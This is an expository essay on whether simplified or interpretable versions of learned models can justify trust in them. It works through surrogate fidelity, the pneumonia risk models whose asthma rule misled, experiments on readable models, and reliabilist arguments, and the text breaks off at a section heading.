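# Whether Simplifying a Learned Model Can Justify Trust in It

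## What it means to simplify a model and to trust it

A learned model is a function whose parameters an algorithm has fitted to data. In a large model, nobody can understand these parameters by reading them. Simplifying a model means replacing or supplementing it with something a person can follow, such as a short formula, a list of rules, a program, or a diagram of its inner steps. People often offer the simple version as a reason to trust the original. It sometimes is, depending on what the simple version shares with the model and what the people who rely on the model need from it.

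### Learned models and their scores

A model might estimate the price of a flat from its floor area and its number of bathrooms. A developer chooses a general form for the model, such as a weighted sum, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the estimates come close to the prices in a list of past sales. The developer then runs a held-out test, which compares the model's estimates with the prices of sales kept out of training. A metric summarizes the comparison in one number, such as the average error in dollars. For yes-or-no questions, the metric might be accuracy, the share of answers that are right.

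A good held-out score is evidence of a model's accuracy, but only on cases like the ones in the test. If the developer tested on city flats and an agent then uses the model for farmhouses, or for flats ten years later, the inputs are no longer like those in the test. Statisticians call this distribution shift, and the old score gives little guidance about how accurate the model will be after it.

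A neural network is a learned model made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Its parameters, called weights, stay fixed once training ends. Its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, vary with the input. The network usually computes each activation by taking a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and then applying a simple non-linear step, such as replacing a negative result with zero. Most large language models are transformers, a kind of network that handles sequences such as the words of a sentence. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each position in the sequence, and an operation called attention controls how much information each position takes in from other positions.

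Researchers can access all of these numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers can observe and change the internal states of an artificial network in a way that a brain does not allow. Changing a value and watching what happens to the output is an intervention. Working out what the numbers mean is harder, and a test score is not enough to do it. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs can run on very different computations, one using features that hold up in new settings and the other using brittle shortcuts.

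### Trust and interpretability

Researchers who study how people work with machines treat trust in a model as an attitude and reliance on it as a behaviour, because either can occur without the other. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who put health questions to language models, cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task affected how much people relied on an AI system, but not how much they trusted it.

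Both the attitude and the behaviour can be unfounded. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to check. The paper uses "contract" to mean the specific thing that a person trusts the model to do, such as predicting correctly or not discriminating by race. The person's trust is warranted only if the model's actual ability to meet the contract causes it. An experimenter can test this by making the model worse and seeing whether trust falls. If someone trusts a model because its screens look well designed, spoiling its predictions will not change that trust, which was therefore unwarranted even when the predictions were excellent. Justified trust, then, is reliance backed by evidence that the model will behave acceptably in its intended use.

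Some of that evidence comes from tests. Jacovi and colleagues write that trust based on tests is "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". Such trust is justified only as far as the test cases resemble the cases the model will face later. Other evidence comes from the model's reasoning. To use it, a person has to understand how the model actually reaches its decisions and already have some idea of what good reasoning about the subject looks like. A small decision tree about an unfamiliar disease therefore gives a layperson no evidence of this kind, even if it is easy to read.

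The same paper gives an example in which an explanation adds information that the accuracy score lacks. A credit model is right half the time, no better than a coin flip. An explanation shows that the model is right more often about some groups of applicants than about others. Its overall accuracy is still 50%, but a loan officer now has some idea which of its decisions to use.

Experiments on whether people use explanations this way are discouraging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 3,800 people predict New York apartment prices, or scaled-down versions of them, with a model's help. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model varied, with either two inputs or eight and the formula either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-input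 formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were. For two unusual apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the model's price was far too high, and people who could see the formula corrected the error less than people who could not. In a later experiment, this difference essentially disappeared when a message flagged the apartments as unusual, so information overload is a plausible cause.

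These were laypeople, but Jacovi and colleagues cite another experiment in which data scientists were also prone to unwarranted trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence without weighing what each one contained. Following a model and spotting its mistakes are evidently different skills.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers call models interpretable, and recommend interpretability as a route to trust, without defining either term. If trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model already deserves it, whether or not it is interpretable. Trust might instead mean feeling at ease with the model, or being confident that it will serve the real goal when the training goal was only a stand-in. Or it might mean being willing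 to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. People lose nothing by handing control to a model that errs only where they err too, but a model that fails on cases people find easy may always need a supervisor.

"Interpretable" also has several meanings. It can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, which Lipton calls simulatability. It can mean that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that mathematicians understand how the training algorithm behaves. It can also mean that someone has produced a post hoc explanation, which may be useful without describing how the model works. Lipton did not accept that some kinds of model are inherently readable, since an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even the weights in a simple weighted sum can mislead.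 In a model of flu risk, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or weak immunity.

On Lipton's account, the demands for interpretability all involve a mismatch between a model's test score and the real consequences of using it. The version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* in *Communications of the ACM* gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier might learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it would still do very well on held-out photographs from the same set. This mismatch is the essay's most useful idea for judging simplifications, because it implies that anyone who asks for one should be able to name what the score leaves out.

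### Surrogates and what they share with the original

A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for a more complex one or describes it. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to feed inputs to the original model, record its outputs, and fit something simple, such as a short decision tree, to those outputs. The true answers are not used at this stage, so fidelity is agreement with the original model rather than with the true answers. A surrogate with perfect fidelity to a bad model makes the same errors. Complexity is whatever makes the surrogate hard to read, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a sum.

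Higher fidelity generally requires a more complex surrogate. In a toy problem, a tree five levels deep with seven leaves matched the original model on 92% of points, and a closer match would generally take a bigger tree. One way to keep a surrogate simple is to apply it to fewer inputs. A global surrogate covers the whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of a single case, where a winding boundary between "yes" and "no" may look almost straight. But someone has to choose the size of the neighbourhood. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted weighted-sum surrogates around one point at several sizes, and the weight on one of the two inputs was positive in the widest neighbourhood and negative in the smaller ones. A user who wanted to know whether that input counted for or against the prediction could get either answer, depending on the size chosen.

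Fidelity concerns outputs, whereas mechanistic faithfulness is agreement between the steps the surrogate uses and the steps the original uses. Suppose the original program computes (x + 1)². Given 3, it adds 1 to get 4, then squares 4 to get 16. The surrogate computes x² + 2x + 1, so it works out 9, 6 and 1 and adds them to get 16. The outputs agree for every number, so fidelity is perfect. But the original computes 4 as an intermediate value, and if an experimenter overwrites that 4 with a 5, the output becomes 25. Nothing in the surrogate corresponds to that value. The surrogate therefore correctly describes what the original returns, but not how the original computes it.

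Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make the same distinction, using the terms behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's activations at each layer, on inputs from a stated distribution. So faithfulness to the steps is a matter of degree, and it too holds for a particular kind of input. They also propose that researchers set the required level of faithfulness first, then look for the least complex explanation that reaches it. That order seems right, since putting simplicity first would favour neat explanations even when they were unfaithful.

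### Explaining the model and explaining the world

An explanation can be about the model or about the part of the world that the model predicts. Suppose a weather model relies entirely on a barometer. The rule "if the reading is high, forecast sun" then explains the model completely and correctly, but it does not explain the weather. Forcing the needle up would change the forecast without changing the weather. Researchers do use fitted models to look for causes in the world, and Lipton allows that interpreting a model may suggest hypotheses, but scientists then have to test those hypotheses separately.

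*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) uses a barometer, a stock example in the philosophy of science, to distinguish models that reproduce a phenomenon from models that explain it. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicts where the planets will appear in the sky, but nobody now thinks it explains why they move. A slide rule multiplies numbers using logarithmic scales, but most people do not multiply that way.

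Craver defends the distinction on practical grounds. Following the philosopher James Woodward, he ties explanation to questions about how a system would behave if one of its parts or conditions were different. Someone with a summary of past behaviour can answer a few of these questions correctly, but someone with an account of the mechanism can answer many more, including questions about when the usual pattern will break down. Understanding, in this sense, is the ability to answer such questions correctly, and an outsider can measure its degree.

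Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the contrast into a requirement on models of the brain. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to components, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, quotes Kaplan as requiring this of at least one variable and one dependency. Ross thinks even this requirement is mistaken, because a two-variable model that leaves out the molecules can explain why neurons with different molecular make-up show the same qualitative pattern of firing. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a looser requirement that Cao and Yamins have since proposed, which allows a model to be more abstract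 than its target and to match its internal structure imperfectly.

Any useful simplification of a neural network will drop most of the detail, so the strictest reading of Kaplan and Craver would rule out nearly all such simplifications. A better test is probably whether the simplified model correctly predicts what would happen if something were changed, including something inside the network, which researchers can check by experiment.

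### A thousand agreements

Suppose a surrogate matches the original model on all of 1,000 randomly drawn test cases. If p is the true rate of disagreement between them, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. For more than about 30 cases, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the 1,000 test cases, it is about 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had done a series of operations without a complication and were tempted to report a risk of zero.

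With 1,000 cases the limit is 0.3%. If the true disagreement rate were higher, 1,000 cases without a disagreement would occur less than one time in twenty. This limit is useful, but it still allows 3,000 disagreements in a million similar cases.

The larger problem is that the 0.3% limit applies only to inputs similar to those tested. Let the original model be f(x) = x and the surrogate be g(x) = |x|, the absolute value of x. The inputs are temperatures in degrees Celsius, and the tester draws all 1,000 of them from a warm summer. The two models agree every time, and the limit is correct for summer readings. But they disagree on every reading below zero. On a January morning at −5 degrees, f returns −5 and g returns 5. Testing a million summer readings would lower the limit to 0.0003% but still provide no evidence about January.

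With both formulas written out, the problem is easy to spot, and anyone can prove without sampling that f and g agree for every x from zero upwards. A simplification can add this kind of knowledge to a score. In practice, though, usually only the surrogate is simple enough to read. Studying |x|, however closely, yields only facts about |x|. Applying those facts to the original requires evidence of how the original computes its answers, or some tests in cold weather.

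### Four questions for every case

The cases range from a hospital risk score to a large language model. In each, someone offers a simpler version of a learned model, or of what it predicts, and the same four questions apply.

1. What did people simplify, and into what? The target may be the model or the world, and the result may cover all inputs or only some.
2. Did the simple version replace the model, or only describe it? A replacement makes the decisions itself, so its own errors are what count, and its fidelity to the old model hardly matters. A description leaves the original running, and wherever the two differ, people are wrong about the system in use.
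3. How did anyone test that the two agree? It matters which inputs the testers tried, and whether they compared outputs alone or also intervened on the steps in between.
4. What could people then predict or prove that the score did not show? A good answer is specific, such as a failure that someone foresaw or a guarantee that covers inputs nobody had tried.

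## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read

In the mid-1990s, a research group based in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home, which costs far less than a hospital stay and is usually more comfortable for patients with mild pneumonia. The group trained several kinds of model to estimate a patient's risk of dying. Neural networks looked the most accurate, but the group judged them too risky to use on patients and chose a simpler model. Caruana, a member of that group, returned to the problem with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They described the earlier decision and used some of the same records to train a model that was both accurate and readable.

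### The first comparison

The records described 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died. For each patient the researchers had 46 facts from around the time of admission, such as age, other illnesses, temperature and blood test results. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods by the death rate among the 30% of test patients with the lowest estimated risk. The rate was under 1.5% for all eight models. Whether the models selected 10% of patients or 60%, their error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. The group calculated that it would need at least 27,000 patients, and often hundreds of thousands, to show a real difference between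 logistic regression and any of the other methods. Logistic regression, the standard method in medical research, computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability. One version had ten parameters, few enough for a paper form, while the neural network had about 600.

On a second set of records, the network seemed to have a much bigger lead. Caruana and colleagues cite an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

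*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reported matching figures, 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, from a study of 2,287 patients. A "dire outcome" could be death, a severe complication or an emergency such as respiratory failure that put the patient in intensive care. But logistic regression had scored 0.83 with half as much training data, and the researchers suspected that their way of choosing its inputs had lowered its score on the full set. A list of 35 if-then rules scored 0.85, which was not significantly worse than the network. Giving up the network therefore probably reduced accuracy by less than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests.

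### The asthma rule

One of the competing methods was a program that learned if-then rules from the records. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give as an example the rule that a patient with systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than those without.

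Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule accurately described the records. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

The rule was dangerous because the model was meant to help doctors decide whom to admit. For that decision, a doctor needs to know the chance that a patient will die if sent home, but a model trained on these records estimates the chance of death given the care that similar patients received. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. The model would estimate an asthma patient's risk at 5%, well below the average of 11%, only because earlier asthma patients received intensive care. A doctor who relied on that estimate would send the patient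 home without that care, where the risk is 25%.

The researchers already knew about this weakness in general terms. Ambrosino and colleagues, and Cooper and colleagues in their 1997 comparison, pointed out that the records covered only hospital patients. To use the records for decisions about home care, the group had to assume that patients at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. The asthma rule identified a specific group of patients for whom this assumption was false.

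The test score could not have revealed the error. As Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, aggressive treatment had reduced deaths among patients with asthma in the test set as well as the training set. A model that included the asthma pattern would rank the test patients more accurately, so a researcher who corrected the pattern should expect the score to fall. A trial comparing patients' outcomes with and without the model might also have caught the error, but the rule exposed it before any patient had depended on the model.

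The difficulty remained in the 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues, even though its records included patients treated at home. Its network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of them had a dire outcome. The researchers estimated that following such recommendations in emergency departments could save the United States nearly $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the estimate assumed that they would have done equally well at home.

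Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the neural networks had certainly found it too. The group could have repaired this fault, for instance by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but it rejected the networks because it could not tell what else needed repair. Perhaps pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, and the networks would recommend sending them home. The group used logistic regression instead. That model's weight for asthma also had the wrong sign, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

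Someone who already suspects a pattern can check for it without a readable model. For asthma, they can switch the input on and off in a neural network and see whether the predicted risk goes down. But a readable model also shows patterns that nobody had thought to look for.

### How the readable model works

Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model, a type of model that statisticians developed in the 1980s, and added terms for pairs of inputs. Its formula is:

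g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, in this case the probability p that the patient dies. The function g converts that probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which contributions can be added. The constant β₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one input, such as age, at each of its values. Each fᵢⱼ gives the extra contribution of two inputs together, and a reader can view it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

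The training algorithm fits the single-input curves first, using many small decision trees, and then searches for pairs of inputs that account for the remaining error. For the pneumonia records, the researchers kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The model therefore consists of 56 graphs and a constant.

To read the age graph, a doctor finds the patient's age on the horizontal axis and reads the height of the curve. The curve is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, crosses zero at around 70, and reaches about +0.35 at 86. The baseline risk is close to 10%, or −2.2 in log-odds. If all the other terms contribute nothing, the risk is about 8% for a 40-year-old and 14% for an 86-year-old. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of dying by at least 2.7 and raises the older patient's risk to about 30% or more.

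The reader also needs to know how much data supports each part of a curve. The age curve dips after 100, but few patients were that old, and the error bars are wide enough that the risk could be constant there. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies additive models to nucleotide sequences, similarly recommends finding where the curve changes and then checking how many cases support the change.

Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its graph has only two heights, and the one for "yes" is lower. A doctor can set the whole graph to zero, so that asthma has no effect on the predicted risk, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The researchers had shifted every graph so that its average over the training patients was zero, so removing one does not bias the predictions as a whole. Removing the graph is also safer than deleting the asthma input and retraining, because the model could then learn part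 of the same pattern from a related input, such as wheezing. A doctor who redraws the graph has to use outside knowledge to choose how much asthma raises the risk, because the records contain no asthma patients who stayed at home.

### Accuracy and what reading turned up

Caruana and colleagues compared their model with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. The last two combine so many decision trees that nobody can read the result. They also tried a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for each.

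| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but the paper reports that the old network beat logistic regression on these pneumonia records by about 0.02, roughly the same lead as the new additive model's. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, also describes the network and the additive model as equally accurate. The additive model's advantage over logistic regression seems to come mainly from the free shape of its curves. When the researchers gave it the fixed ranges that doctors drew up for logistic regression, such as ages 40 to 54, its score fell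 by about 0.01, which was most of its lead.

Readable models sometimes perform worse than black-box models. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black-box model scored 0.917 and an additive model scored 0.900. This gap is relevant to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for using readable models in high-stakes decisions. However, the additive model used smooth curves called splines, which Caruana and colleagues had found less accurate than curves built from trees, so a better additive model might have closed some of the gap.

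The asthma pattern appeared in the new pneumonia model, where chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like asthma patients, got care earlier or got more of it, and recommended further investigation. The 1990s group had not recognized either of the two new patterns, although some of its models were readable in principle. This may be because the rule learner's models in the 1997 comparison had 204 rules on average.

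The graph for heart rate also looked strange, because it was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, the range that includes most healthy people. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. The database had stored both normal and missing heart rates as zero, so 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. A hospital that entered real heart rates into the model would have been using a part of the curve with no data behind it. Someone could predict this distribution shift from the graph but not from the test score, because the test records used the same coding.

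In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, and said it would not be safe to use unless a human expert could first understand and edit it. The pneumonia case is good support for that rule, but a model can be too large for an expert to check even when every part is readable. The hospital-return model had 4,456 terms. Instead of going through them all, Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that most raised the risk for each of three patients. That helps a doctor understand a high prediction, but it would not reveal something like the asthma pattern, which lowers the predicted risk and so would not be among the six.

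### What a readable curve leaves open

The researchers trained the readable model directly on the patients' outcomes, as a replacement for the neural networks rather than a surrogate, so nobody had to ask how faithfully it copied them. Its graphs are the model itself, but they don't show what causes what. The asthma graph correctly describes both the model and the hospital records, yet a reader who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would be badly wrong.

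Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the graphs causally, though they admit it is tempting. Adding or removing an input and retraining the model would change other curves, because the model divides the contribution to a prediction among related inputs. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and its effects on insurance and access to care, or be an accident of the data. The second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently.

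That last possibility shows how much depends on the reader's expectations. If doctors treated very old patients less aggressively, more of them would die, and the curve would rise with age. Past treatment would have distorted the curve, as it did for asthma, but nobody would find the result odd because readers expect risk to rise with age. The asthma pattern stood out because it contradicted what doctors already knew. A reader without that knowledge could miss the problem, and so could a doctor reading a similar graph for a less well understood disease.

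The pair terms add another way to misread the model. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) explains that the basic form is easy to interpret because each input appears in only one term. With pair terms, an input can appear in several. Age has its own rising curve, but it also appears in a pair with cancer. That pair's heat map shows extra risk that is greatest for the youngest cancer patients and declines with age. A doctor who looked only at the age curve would misjudge young patients with cancer.

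### Whether readable models improve people's decisions

The pneumonia researchers had medical expertise and time to think, and they read their model before anyone used it. People who use a model for one case after another are in a different position. The four apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are the most careful test of whether readability helps such users. They had 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 participants, and the researchers preregistered each one, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

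In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Some participants could see the model's two-input formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another group had no model.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw other versions. They reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect it, and the difference was not significant in the second experiment. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model estimated prices better than people without one, though they would have done better still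 by copying its predictions. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the group that saw all eight weights did worst at both guessing the model's predictions and estimating prices.

The overpriced apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people corrected its price less when they could see the formula. The second experiment divided all prices by ten to bring them nearer to the American median, and the results were similar.

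In the third experiment, participants instead estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and then could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first guessed $600,000, saw a prediction of $1 million and settled on $800,000 had moved halfway, for a score of 0.5. Seeing the two-input formula did not significantly change this score, and it no longer made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

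The researchers think two things may have gone wrong in the earlier experiments. One is information overload, which the warning message in the fourth experiment seems to have reduced. The other is anchoring, the pull of a number that someone already has in mind. People who knew the formula could work out the model's inflated price, and they wrote it down just before giving their own estimate. People who could not see the formula tended to assume that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they wrote down a lower price. If this is right, people were misled partly because they could predict the model's output.

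These participants were laypeople using one simple model, and doctors might do better. More recent evidence is not much more encouraging. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecast demand for bikes using either a black-box model or a transparent one that came with plots of its inputs. The average error was about 6% lower with the transparent model (108.75 versus 115.90), but the difference was not statistically significant.

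Other experiments have tested what makes a model easy to follow. Lage and colleagues gave people sets of rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, and asked them to work out what the rules recommended. New intermediate concepts added the most difficulty, followed by extra length and then repeated terms. Using aliens prevented people from relying on prior knowledge. This isolated their ability to follow rules, but it also excluded the kind of knowledge that doctors needed to see that the asthma rule was dangerous.

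The researchers who designed the apartment experiments did use the model's readability to find its mistakes. They could see that the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the rest of the apartment, and they invented the three-bathroom apartment to exploit this. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Like the pneumonia researchers, they were looking for a failure and had time to find one, whereas the participants had to price one apartment after another.

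## Medicines that work without a known mechanism

The pneumonia group rejected its neural networks because nobody could understand them. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that this is a poor reason to reject a medical tool. Doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody knew when there was good evidence that patients got better, and London wanted them to judge learned models in the same way. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes this as a consistency argument that if a good trial is enough for a drug, it should be enough for a model.

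### Aspirin, lithium and radical surgery

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for more than fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. But they had evidence that both drugs worked. The strongest evidence of this kind comes from a randomized controlled trial, which assigns patients by chance to receive a treatment or not. With enough patients, the two groups differ systematically only in the treatment, so if the treated group does better, the treatment works, whether or not anyone knows its mechanism.

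Plausible mechanisms have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, because they thought that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers also tried to protect people at high risk of lung cancer by giving them beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer, and died more often, than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development never win approval, so before a trial, a good theory is apparently a poor guide to whether a drug will work.

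London concluded that doctors who choose a readable model over a more accurate one may give up real benefits to patients for an explanation of doubtful value. In a passage quoted in Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026), London calls prioritizing readability over accuracy "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking".

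Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and London wanted them to approve an accurate model only for the particular decisions on which someone had tested it, preferably in trials that measured what happened to patients. On this view, the asthma pattern was a reason not to use hospital records to decide who could stay at home, and a regulator could have forbidden that use without reading any model. That is fair, although the researchers discovered the specific danger from a rule they could read.

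### What makes a process reliable

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) gave a more general account of when people may believe a computer's results without following the computation. They were writing about simulations, which can take far more steps than a person could check. They started from process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs.

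Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, but a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck and gives the drinker no such assurance. Either way, the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. If a reliable simulation leads a person to believe, for example, that an epidemic will peak in March, then that belief is justified. A simulation is reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, so one correct forecast is not enough. In Goldman's theory, the process that produces a belief has to be reliable, but the believer doesn't have to show that it is. Durán and Formanek also require scientists to give reasons for trusting the methods they used to check the simulation. Those reasons may need support in turn, and Durán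 and Formanek admit that they have no answer to where this chain ends.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
2. Robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways agree.
3. The record of successes and failures of similar methods.
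4. Expert knowledge, both in building the simulation and in judging whether its results are plausible.

An example of robustness analysis is a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. The first represented individual people and their contacts, and the second represented whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The second predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would be infected, and the researchers traced this difference to the second simulation's assumption that people mix evenly.

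Of the four sources, Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation as stronger than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic. But validation data are scarce in climate science, so more depends on the experts there.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and explains why accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to label faces as criminal or non-criminal, and it had an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán still denies that the network's label would justify anyone in believing that a person was a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with anything researchers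 know about crime.

Durán therefore asks for evidence of good technical performance, a sound connection with existing scientific knowledge, and acceptance by the relevant community after debate and replication. These requirements make the theory more plausible but weaken the claim that nobody needs to look inside the model. It is often much less obvious what a network uses than it was in the face example, where the network had only faces to go on. Grote describes a study of networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. A doctor who knew only that the input was an X-ray would have had no reason to object to the diagnoses.

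Grote also complains that computational reliabilism is too vague to apply. It doesn't specify how accurate or robust a medical model must be, and Durán accepts that it has no rule for weighing conflicting indicators.

### Running a model and seeing inside it

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that people usually want interpretable models as a way to get something else, such as a justified decision or freedom from discrimination. In Krishnan's view, treating interpretability as the goal makes people overlook other ways to get those things.

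Buijsman sets out three problems that Krishnan considers. The first is how to justify believing a model's output, and Krishnan gives the reliabilist answer that a good enough track record justifies the belief. The second is how to detect discrimination, which an auditor can do by comparing outcomes across groups of people, using the model's outputs but not its inner workings. The third is how a doctor who disagrees with a model should combine their own judgment with its output, and Krishnan suggests that it may be enough to know which inputs the model used. The answer about discrimination is convincing, at least once people have agreed on what would count as fair. The last answer is weaker, because Buijsman cites several experiments in which seeing how important each input was to the model's output improved people's decisions little or not at all.

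Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the boldest claim, using a "ladder" of four levels of access to a model:

| Level | What a person can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because they don't know that the model exists |
| 1 | See some inputs and outputs, but run the model only in limited ways |
| 2 | Run the model at will on any input, without seeing inside |
| 3 | Run the model at will and understand how it works |

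Shen argues that level 2 is both necessary and sufficient for evaluating trust, and that understanding how the model works is neither. To argue that level 2 is sufficient, Shen adopts the idea of a contract from Jacovi and colleagues and defines a contract as a set of measurable properties of the model's behaviour on some range of inputs. A person who can run the model on any input can measure these properties, and can therefore judge whether the model will fulfil the contract.

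This follows from the definitions, but it assumes that the tester has suitable inputs and, to measure accuracy, the right answers as well. Shen recognizes that people often lack these before they put a model to use. They then have to estimate the probability that the model will fulfil the contract from other evidence, and examining how the model works can provide some. For example, if someone discovers that an image classifier recognizes chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, they can predict that it will miss sauce without a spoon, without collecting any photographs. Shen accepts that interpretability can save data in this way and is especially good at revealing failures. This view is much milder than the claim in the paper's subtitle that interpretability is "not necessary or sufficient".

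Shen argues more convincingly that inspection alone is rarely enough. Approving a complex model because its workings look sensible would be like approving a drug because the theory behind it is attractive. Formal proof is another possible source of trust, but testing is still useful even when a proof exists. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about a piece of code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

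### Where a model differs from a drug

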